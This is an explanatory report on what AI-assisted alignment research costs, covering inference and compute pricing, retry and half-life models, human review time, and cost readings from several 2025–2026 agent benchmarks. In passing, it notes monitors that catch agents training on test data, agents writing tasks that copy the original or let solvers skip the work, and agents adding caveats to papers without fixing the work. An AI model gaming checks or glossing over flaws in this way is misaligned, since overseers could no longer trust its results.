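# Inference Cost and Compute Budgets in AI-Assisted Alignment Research

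## What it means for AI research help to be affordable

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It ranges from faults that developers can already measure, such as a chatbot abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees, to the unsolved problem of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

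AI companies now give parts of alignment research to AI systems. Whether that makes sense depends first on whether the systems can do the work, and then on what it costs. A result can cost little compared with a researcher's salary and still be unaffordable for a team that has no computing budget left. It can also fit the budget and be a poor way to spend it.

### What an agent does, and what it uses up

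The systems in question are agents, language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can write code, launch experiments and act on the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one such loop in detail. Its agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and try to reduce a known fault in a much smaller model. An agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what other agents have tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper. Monitoring models then check the code for problems such as training on test data. Once they approve it, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, a chip used to train and run AI models. A separate program scores the result, the agent shares the score with the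 other agents, and the cycle repeats for up to 48 hours.

Each cycle uses tokens, experiment compute and people's time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and inference is running a trained model to process tokens. The agent uses tokens for every paper it reads and every line of code it writes, and the monitoring models use more to check the agent's work.

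Experiment compute is the chip time used to train and test models during research, and it can cost far more than the tokens. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Each agent had 32 GPUs available throughout. METR found that experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it attributes much of that to its own inefficient set-up. The split would be quite different for an agent that trains one small model at a time.

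People's time is the easiest input to overlook when budgeting for AI research help. Somebody has to choose the problem, decide what counts as success and judge the results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that when its own researchers used agents, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. The burden may well be heavier in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment with such agents, acknowledges that the company chose a problem with a single objective score, that most alignment problems are "fuzzier", and that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods.

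### What a developer charges and what it pays

Outside users mostly reach the strongest models through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to a model and get text back. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes the usual arrangement, in which many customers pay by the token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription. The API price is what the developer charges, which can differ greatly from what it spends on chips, data centres and power.

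The gap between Anthropic's revenue and its serving costs became clearer when the company filed the prospectus for its share sale, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The filing shows revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year and $2.38 billion spent on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That leaves 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

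By those ratios, $500 of usage would have cost Anthropic about $440 to serve in early 2025 and about $73 in early 2026. These estimates are rough because they average over all models and over both subscriptions and API sales, and they leave out the fees that go to cloud companies for reselling the product. The cost of serving additional usage can also differ from the average, since Anthropic sometimes has to buy extra capacity at short notice and at a higher unit price. Still, an API bill could now overstate the developer's expense by a factor of nearly seven.

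The distinction matters most inside the companies. OpenAI says the median researcher in its organisation uses more than $600 of inference a day "at API prices". Its cash outlay is presumably much lower, since it does not pay those prices itself. Inference is still far from free for a developer's own safety team. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware, and customers want more of it than the company has. Chips that serve an internal agent cannot serve a paying customer at the same time, so the compute has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use.

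For a university group or a small nonprofit, the cost is the API price. For a team inside an AI developer, the serving cost is closer to a lower bound on the true cost, and the API price is a rough guide to what the developer might have earned from the same chips.

### Agent-hours and human-equivalent hours

A second confusion is between agent-hours and human-equivalent hours. An agent-hour is one hour of clock time during which one agent runs. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person would do in one hour, however long the agent takes to do it.

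OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the runtime of helper agents that other agents start, many of them running in parallel. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full agent-workday, so the figure does not mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

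METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, instead rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It does not count the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

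One agent-hour can be worth several human-equivalent hours, or none. If an agent takes one hour to attempt a task that would take a person four, and succeeds half the time, it needs two agent-hours per success on average, so each agent-hour is worth two human-equivalent hours. This may overstate the agent's value, because METR times people with little background in the task, and it thinks they probably take longer than a professional doing equivalent work in their own job. If a researcher who knew the code would need only two hours, each agent-hour is worth one human-equivalent hour.

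Comparing an agent's hourly price with a researcher's hourly wage is not very informative. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a finished result from the agent with the cost of the same result from a person.

### Three tests

That comparison, the wage test, is the first of three tests that any claim of affordability has to pass. The AI passes if its full cost, including failed attempts and human checking, is less than what a person would cost for a result of the same quality.

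The budget test compares the cost of the help with the team's compute allocation, which is the share of a company's compute, in dollars or chip-hours, that the team may use over a set period. The best-use test compares the result with what else the same compute could have produced.

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a change in training makes a model more willing to deceive its users. An AI agent can do the study for $500, all costs included, while a researcher would need eight hours at $150 an hour, or $1,200. The agent passes the wage test because it is $700 cheaper. But it fails the budget test, because it is the 24th and the team has already spent its $20,000 compute allocation for the month. The $700 saving doesn't help, since it would fall on the payroll, and companies do not necessarily let a team turn salary into compute. Either the researcher does the study by hand or the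 team waits until the first of the month.

Small changes to the case can change the verdict. If the team still has $500, the study passes the budget test as well. It might then fail the best-use test if that $500 is the only money left for a safety evaluation of a model due for release on Friday. If the agent would instead cost $2,000, it plainly fails the wage test, but running it could still be quite reasonable if every researcher is booked for weeks and $5,000 of the allocation will lapse at the end of the month.

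Cases like that last one may be uncommon. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR argues that agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If he is right, the wage test will seldom rule out work that an agent can do, and most refusals will come from the budget and best-use tests. Cheap tasks also add up. Two people who each used as much inference as OpenAI's median researcher would spend the hypothetical team's $20,000 in about 17 working days at API prices.

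There is some evidence that compute inside a frontier laboratory usually has another use, so the best-use test describes a real choice. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models for security reasons in August 2026, most of the freed chip time went to training and experiments on other models within a week.

### Where the $150 comes from, and how far to trust it

The $1,200 in the invented case is based on a wage of $150 an hour, which several published comparisons also use. METR uses this wage to match a salary of $300,000 a year, which it calls reasonable starting pay for a junior AI researcher. The conversion implies 2,000 working hours a year, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. Chen and colleagues use the same rate, which they describe as "the $150 per hour we pay our human researchers".

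The agreement is weaker than it looks. The sentence from Chen and colleagues appears in a passage about 28 outside researchers, whom the team recruited through the contractor Surge AI to propose methods for comparison with the agents', so it may refer to their fee rather than to the pay of Anthropic's staff. METR's number is an assumption about a junior salary, and METR warns that the true cost of the human effort could be significantly higher or lower.

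An estimate of $150 an hour is probably too low. An employer also pays for benefits, payroll taxes, managers and office space, and not every paid hour goes into research. If overheads add 30% to a $300,000 salary, and 1,400 of the 2,000 hours are productive, a productive hour costs about $279. Both inputs are invented, but neither is extreme. Research hours are also hard to count. One of the two leading speedrun contributors METR interviewed spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and treated that time as spread across all his entries. METR leaves those hours out of its estimate, along with the $3,000 to $4,000 that each contributor spent on GPUs, so its estimate of the human cost covers only labour.

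The scarcity of researchers supports the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, and that each hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer work that needs human judgment. If so, a researcher's hour is worth more to the team than the salary attached to it, and an agent that frees the hour saves more than $150. The team has an interest in claiming a shortage, since it was building agents to relieve it, but a laboratory would seem to have little reason to build such agents if skilled people were easy to hire.

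In other situations $150 is too high. A salaried researcher waiting for a training run can do a small study at almost no extra cost, because the company pays their salary either way. Some tasks do not need a researcher, so the fair comparison is with a cheaper engineer or assistant. When the hours are measured on people new to the task, as in METR's timings, the estimated human cost is too high even if the wage is right.

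These doubts matter more when the AI costs nearly as much as the researcher time it replaces. In the invented case, the agent costs $500 and replaces eight hours of work, so it passes the wage test at any wage above $62.50 an hour. About the only researcher who could do the work for less is one with an idle day. If the agent had cost $1,100, the break-even wage would have been $137.50, and a modest error in the estimated value of a researcher's hour would be enough to reverse the answer.

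## Counting the full cost of one accepted result

To apply the wage test, a team needs one number for the agent's side of the comparison, the cost per accepted result:

cost per accepted result = (tokens × price per token + experiment compute + human time) ÷ share of attempts accepted

The expression in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Human time includes writing the instructions and checking the work, priced at the wage of whoever does it. Dividing by the share of attempts that pass review spreads the cost of the failures over the successes.

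In the invented case of the $500 study, one attempt might use $60 of tokens, 20 GPU-hours at $2 each and one hour of a researcher's time at $150, for a total of $250. If half of all attempts pass review, an accepted study costs $500. Free tokens would lower that to $380, and raising the share accepted to three quarters, at the original token price, would lower it to $333.

The formula slightly overstates the agent's cost, because a team can write a brief once and reuse it for every attempt. Human costs need a similar adjustment, since people's work sometimes fails review too. If four in five of a researcher's studies pass, the $1,200 study costs $1,500 per accepted result.

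Published accounts rarely cover costs other than tokens, but Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) do in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave one agent about ten weeks to redesign an image-recognition model, one change at a time. Its roughly 150 training jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4,800, or roughly $48 for each of the hundred or so changes it tested. One early change produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, so most of the later experiments on that dataset added very little accuracy.

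The researchers' record of human involvement has nine entries. People wrote the brief, decided when to move to harder data, gave the agent access to the research literature and told it when it had stalled. They left the choice of experiments to the agent, though one revision of the brief listed five example directions and the agent later tried versions of all five. The full cost of the result also includes the hours people spent on this work.

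### Why long sessions use so many tokens

At each step, an agent's software resends the model the whole history of the session, including the task, the files it has opened and the output of every command. Quartz, in an article on the computing demands of agents, describes how this history grows with every action, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Over 100 steps the model reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 200,000, for a total of about 10 million. Over 200 steps it reads about 40 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the shorter session costs about $50 and the longer one about $200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

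Developers can charge less for text the model has already read, because their servers can store it in processed form. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the 100-step session falls to about $6 and the 200-step session to about $22. The discount takes nearly 90% off both bills, but doubling the session length still multiplies the cost by 3.7. An agent can also replace its older history with a summary, which limits the growth in cost but risks losing something the agent needs later.

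Waiting can be expensive for the same reason. Safdar and Saadeldin had to amend their brief to stop the agent from repeatedly checking whether a training job had finished, since each check is another call to the model. After the change, the agent ended its turn when it submitted a job, and an outside signal woke it when the job finished.

Even with these measures, the token bill is hard to predict. Quartz cites a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, so an average from two or three runs is a weak basis for a budget.

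### What retries do to the cost

The share of attempts accepted usually falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), showed that a constant chance of failure during each minute that a person would need for the task can explain agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks. An agent's success rate therefore halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of four hours completes half of all four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and an eighth of twelve-hour tasks.

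*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this rule into a cost comparison. Let t be the hours a person would need for the task, w the person's hourly wage, and c the cost of an agent's attempt per hour of task length. One attempt then costs c × t and succeeds with probability p = 2^(−t/h).

If the team retries until an attempt succeeds, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. To see why, call that number N. The team always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it ends up back where it started, so N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p. The two costs are:

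agent: c × t × 2^(t/h)

person: w × t

They are equal when 2^(t/h) = w/c. The break-even task length is therefore:

t = h × log2(w/c)

Here log2(w/c) is the number of times c has to double to reach w. With a wage of $150, a half-life of four hours and an agent that costs $15 per hour of task length, w/c is 10 and its log2 is about 3.3, so the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 13 hours. If the agent's price falls to $1.50, the limit rises to about 27 hours. This tenfold price cut adds only 3.3 half-lives, and doubling the half-life to eight hours at the original price would also raise the limit to about 27 hours.

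Past the break-even point, the agent's cost rises steeply. Stakenborg's example uses a half-life of five hours and $17.60 of inference per hour of task length. On an eight-hour task, the agent costs $597, compared with $1,200 for a person. On a 40-hour task, it needs 256 attempts on average and costs $243,000, compared with $6,000 for a person.

Stakenborg concludes that price cuts alone cannot make long tasks viable and that the half-life is nearly all that matters. The post's equation supports the general point, but Stakenborg overstates it by claiming that doubling the half-life from five hours to ten would move the break-even point from 12–16 hours to 40–60 hours. In the equation, the break-even point is proportional to the half-life, so it would double, from about 15 hours to about 31.

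### Where the retry model can go wrong

The derivation depends on three doubtful assumptions: the failure rate is constant, attempts are independent, and recognising a failure takes no resources.

Stakenborg revised the model after Ord pointed to Gus Hamilton's re-analysis of METR's data. In Hamilton's analysis, an agent's chance of failing in any given hour falls as it gets further into a task. The chance of success is then 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k is below 1, and Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. With k = 0.7 and the same wage and half-life as before, break-even moves from 13 hours to about 22 at the higher price, and from 27 hours to about 60 at the lower one. Price cuts matter a good deal more on this curve than on the original. The two curves fit the existing data about equally well and differ mainly on long tasks, where there are few measurements.

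If attempts are not independent, retrying is less useful than the formula implies. An agent that always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the other half has a 50% success rate, but retrying its failed tasks wastes money. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent attempts.

Another commenter on the post, Clara Torres Latorre, suspected that real tasks are messier than METR's and that agents would be less viable outside well-defined work. Stakenborg lists considerations in favor of agents, such as the chance that a person can finish an agent's failed attempt faster than they could do the task from scratch.

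Splitting the work also helps. In the running example, a 24-hour task costs $23,040 if the agent retries the whole task, compared with $3,600 for a person. Split into six four-hour pieces, it costs $720 in agent attempts, plus perhaps $900 if a researcher spends an hour briefing and checking each piece. But as Stakenborg acknowledges, novel research may not divide into pieces that somebody can brief and check separately.

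### Paying somebody to check

The assumption that recognising failures costs nothing may be the least realistic for research. A crash is obvious, but somebody has to read the work to find out that an agent drew the wrong conclusion from a working experiment. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from published papers and compared their conclusions with the papers' findings. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the findings it recovered. Most failures came from planning the research and drawing conclusions rather than from writing or running the code. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but errors in planning and interpretation cost more to catch than crashes do.

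Suppose that checking an attempt takes a fixed fraction r of the time a person would need to do the task. Each attempt then costs (c + r × w) × t, and the break-even length becomes h × log2(w/(c + r × w)). With the $150 wage and the four-hour half-life, the agent is the cheaper choice up to these lengths:

| Checking time per attempt | Agent at $15 per task-hour | Agent at $1.50 per task-hour | Free agent |
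|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 hours | 26.6 hours | No limit |
| 10% of task length | 9.3 hours | 12.7 hours | 13.3 hours |
| 20% of task length | 6.9 hours | 9.0 hours | 9.3 hours |

With no checking, a tenfold price cut adds 13 hours to the longest task on which an agent can compete. If each attempt needs a check that takes a tenth as long as the task, the same cut adds about three and a half hours, and even an agent that cost nothing to run could not compete on tasks longer than 13 hours. Stakenborg's figures include oversight but count its cost roughly once per task, which adds about $90 to the eight-hour example. That example needs three attempts on average, so counting oversight for every attempt would add about another $180.

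### What two benchmarks measured

Researchers have started to measure agents' costs on research tasks, but they mostly count only inference. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 tasks that gave an agent between 2 and 12 hours to improve a model, an algorithm or a computing system. A program scored the final version on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting point and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times.

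| Model | Average score | Best of three | Inference per run | Inference for three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $89.90 | $269.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $16.50 | $49.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.681 | 0.757 | $33.00 | $99.00 |

The scores of 0.790 for Opus 4.7 and 0.772 for GPT-5.5 are each the best of three runs, but the costs of $89.90 and $16.50 are for one run. Three GPT-5.5 runs cost $49.50, and the best of them scores 0.772 on average, which is still higher than the 0.739 that Opus 4.7 averages on a single $89.90 run.

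That strategy works because a program picks the best run at almost no cost. If a researcher had to read all three runs, the two extra reviews would cost more than the $40 saved once each took more than about eight minutes.

The dollar figures are too high for a buyer who gets discounts on repeated text, because Li and colleagues priced every input token at the full rate to keep the models comparable. The figures also exclude the cost of chips and people.

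The cost of a result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. Li and colleagues looked for new methods among the 252 best solutions, one for each pairing of model and task, and found three. Inference for five of the seven models cost about $15,900 over all runs, so each new method cost more than $5,300. This is a harsh way to count, because the agents were asked only to raise a score. Still, a team that wanted new methods would have had to pay roughly that much for them.

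Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, measured acceptance more directly. They asked five agents to write new training tasks for a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after reading records of its attempts at an existing task. Each agent had 45 minutes per task and made two attempts at each of 24 assignments. For a new task to be accepted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to solve it at least once and at most four times in six tries. The task also could not have a disqualifying defect, such as being a disguised copy of the original or letting a solver reach the answer without doing the work.

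| Agent | Right difficulty | Share of those without defects | Usable overall | Attempts per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 21% | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 20% | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100% | 15% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 10% | 9.6 |

A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. The higher figure equals about 11 minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, so the agents are probably far cheaper than people even though they discard most of what they write. Luo and colleagues also gave the strongest agent four times as long. Its score rose substantially while the cost of a usable task hardly changed, so acceptance seems to have risen roughly in proportion to spending.

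DeepSeek-V4-Pro's row shows how much the estimated cost depends on the quality of the check. It had the highest share of tasks at the right difficulty, but 7 of those 12 tasks had disqualifying defects. The easiest way to match the original's difficulty is to stay close to the original. A reviewer who tested only for difficulty would have accepted all 12 and underestimated the cost of a usable task by a factor of 2.4.

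The full check involves six attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at every new task, plus a judge running on Claude Opus 5. The judge has up to 40 minutes, nearly as long as the agent had to write the task.

### When no result passes

If no attempts pass, the formula divides by zero and the cost per accepted result is undefined. This happened in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and a separate allowance of GPU time. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

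Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had spent just over a third of one token budget and about 41% of the other, roughly $2,200 in total. If a third attempt at a similar price had succeeded, the cost per accepted paper would have been around $3,400 in tokens alone.

Two rejections are weak evidence about the true acceptance rate. An agent whose papers passed one time in three would fail twice in a row 44% of the time. The agents' logs are more discouraging than the rejections. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or hand-picked data, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never started over. When other AI systems criticised the work in reviews, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

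Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. They think more time or money would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults. If these failures come from how the agents approach research, another attempt would probably fail in the same way, and the retry formula would understate the cost.

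Review was expensive too. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading in this depth takes experts days. Two working days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400 per paper, about twice what each Opus 4.8 agent spent on tokens. Cheaper reviewing can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

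AI reviewers might bring the cost down. In this study they raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the tool would have recognised a good one.

The money did produce some useful work. The agents did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own GPU set-ups. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. A team that wanted only a literature review and a set of first experiments might have accepted both.

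The verdict itself warrants caution because the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are also known sceptics of imminent runaway AI progress, as they disclose. The study's leaders plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### What happens to review when output grows

Software teams, like research teams, can find that checking takes more time than they have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. Output per active developer roughly doubled in ten months, from 21 to 44 pull requests a month.

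Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The company coped mainly by passing the work to AI reviewers, whose share of pull requests rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

This affects the denominator of the cost formula. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, against 91% before the target, so the share accepted changed little, but acceptance meant less than before. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss undiscovered defects. Errors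 in alignment research may be even less likely to show up later, because a wrong conclusion about whether a model deceives its users does not necessarily make any software fail.

The company's spending on Claude Code, its main tool, also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19, which at $150 an hour still pays for only about eight minutes of a reviewer's time. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for depth of review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without a person reading them.

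## Working out an agent's hourly rate

The retry formula uses a price per attempt, which most of the examples so far have assumed. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates what real agents cost. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human-equivalent hours. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of about two hours, so if attempting a two-hour task cost $50, its hourly cost would be $25.

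Ord asked how this figure changes as models improve. Time horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years. Over the same period, by his figures, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the horizon and the cost of reaching it both triple every year, agents keep the same price relative to people. If the cost grows faster, each new record is worse value than the last, and a forecast based on the records will predict when an agent can do a task but not when it is worth paying for.

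### Why the total bill is no help

The simplest method, comparing what METR spent on testing each model with the model's horizon, does not work, as Ord learned when he asked METR for the data. METR's headline figures are meant to show the best a model can do at any price, so METR keeps raising the spending until the success rate levels off. The total is sometimes just enough to reach that plateau and sometimes many times more than necessary.

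An invented agent shows how much this matters:

| Spending per attempt | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 15 minutes | $8 |
| $5 | 1 hour | $5 |
| $20 | 2 hours | $10 |
| $100 | 2.5 hours | $40 |
| $400 | 2.8 hours | $143 |

An evaluator who stopped at $100 would estimate this agent's rate at $40 an hour, a third of the $120 that Ord uses for a human software engineer. After spending $400, the same evaluator would conclude that the agent costs more per hour than the engineer, although the extra $300 lengthened its horizon by only 12%.

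### The sweet spot and the saturation point

Ord found a way around the problem in a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots several models' time horizons against spending per task on logarithmic axes. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost on this chart. If an agent spends C dollars to reach a horizon of h hours, its hourly cost is r = C/h. In logarithms, this is log h = log C − log r, so each value of r gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower rates lie further to the left. For each model, he found the leftmost line that touches its curve. That line gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and he calls the point of contact the "sweet spot". The invented agent reaches its sweet spot when it spends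 $5, at a rate of $5 an hour.

At the sweet spot, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%, and beyond it by less than 1%. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing returns set in, which is slightly wrong. Returns start to diminish earlier, when an extra dollar first adds less than the dollar before it. The sweet spot comes when an extra dollar starts to add less than the average dollar so far. This correction doesn't change the hourly costs he reads off.

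He also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by about 1%, and doubling the spending lengthens it by about 7%. The invented agent reaches this point at around $100. Ord concedes that one tenth is arbitrary, but some such rule is needed because evaluators push some models much further along the plateau than others.

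### What the 2025 models cost

Ord read the following rates off the chart for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The last column adds the cost of failed attempts, which his rates leave out.

| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost per attempt | Hourly cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | $80 |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 | $700 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 |
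| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4 | Start of plateau | $13 | $26 |

Every point on the chart is a 50% horizon, so the retry formula doubles each figure. At two hours, GPT-5 seems to cost the same as the engineer, but it costs twice as much once failures are included.

Even $240 is too low, because real retries are not independent. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Take 30 two-hour tasks and assume that "inconsistent" means succeeding half the time. The first round costs $7,200 and completes 15 tasks, at $480 each. Retrying the 15 failures costs $3,600 and completes two or three more, at about $1,440 each. An engineer would do each of them for $240, so a team that can recognise the failures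 should give them to an engineer instead of retrying.

The engineer's $120 presumably leaves out failures as well, since METR mostly bases its task lengths on the times of people who succeeded. If one human attempt in five failed, including failures would raise the figure to $150.

The cheapest rates differ between models by a factor of about 100, while the horizons differ by a factor of about 15. Where a task falls on a model's curve matters almost as much as which model does it. A GPT-5 attempt costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. An o3 attempt at its full horizon costs $525, compared with $180 for an engineer. This is an exception to Cunningham's view that agents do a task cheaply or not at all.

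Splitting the work helps on these readings too. If a two-hour job divides into three 40-minute pieces, GPT-5 would need about six attempts at roughly $9 each, for a total of $52 instead of $480 for the unsplit job. Ten minutes of checking per attempt adds $120 at the engineer's rate. The total of $172 is still less than the engineer's $240, but most of it pays for checking.

### Does frontier ability arrive at impractical prices?

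Ord then compared the models and found that, at their sweet spots, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, though he calls the correlation weak. He found the same tendency at their saturation points, which are closer to what METR's headline figures measure, and concluded that peak performance was nearing an impractical price. If the trend continues, a model that can do a week's work may at first cost more than the person it would replace, and buyers would have to wait for the price to fall. Ord describes his evidence as moderate and lists several weaknesses in it, some of which matter more than others.

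The most serious problem is with OpenAI's prices. METR's page suggests that METR estimated them from the prices of o1, an earlier model, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If they were a third of what the chart shows, o3 at its full horizon would cost about $233 per success, still nearly twice the engineer's rate. GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks would fall from $240 to $80, making it cheaper than the engineer. The finding that agents' costs had reached human levels rests largely on these two models.

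Among the other models, the evidence for a rise is thinner. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a much longer horizon than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but both had the same lowest rate of 40 cents an hour. Ord asked how hourly costs change over time, but he plotted them against horizon instead of release date and fitted no trend line. His conclusion that they are rising exponentially therefore depends on how a few plotted points look. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds that all of the models were state of the art at release, so the comparison leaves out later price falls.

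Some of the curves also jump upwards at the end. Ord attributed this to models that hold back an answer until the last moment. On a later chart with the same jump, METR explains that it reminds agents to submit when they are about to run out of tokens and counts every unfinished run as a failure. An agent that solved a task early but kept working would therefore appear to need the whole budget.

The way evaluators collect such curves may have a similar effect. On the later chart, METR gives each model one fixed budget and works out the results at smaller amounts from what the agent had finished when it had spent that much. But an agent that knows it has only $5 may work differently from one that has $100. METR (2026) warns that these results are comparable with those from runs with smaller budgets only if the agent's expectations about the rest of the run do not affect its behaviour. If the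 dollar chart has the same design, both problems would make agents look more expensive than they are, especially at small budgets.

The horizons are uncertain as well. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An attempt that cost $240 at that model's horizon would therefore come to between $41 and $192 an hour. Much of this error is common to all models, so it affects comparisons between agents less than comparisons with people. METR (2026) has since revised many of its horizons, mostly within the earlier ranges, but Ord's readings predate the revision.

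Finally, some kinds of work may not have a saturation point. METR's researchers expected agents' scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off quickly with more inference. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a member of the team recalls that the scores never quite leveled off. The cost of peak performance has no clear meaning on such tasks, because a larger budget always gives a higher score.

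### Whether the pattern held for 2026 models

There seems to be no version of the dollar chart for 2026 models. METR's running list of time horizons does not give costs, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This makes the horizon that Ord's method divides by uncertain for the strongest models.

METR's later chart, published with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, uses tokens instead of dollars. Ord sees the same link between horizon and cost in this chart, but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which supports his suspicion about the prices. METR cautions that token counts are not directly comparable between models. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

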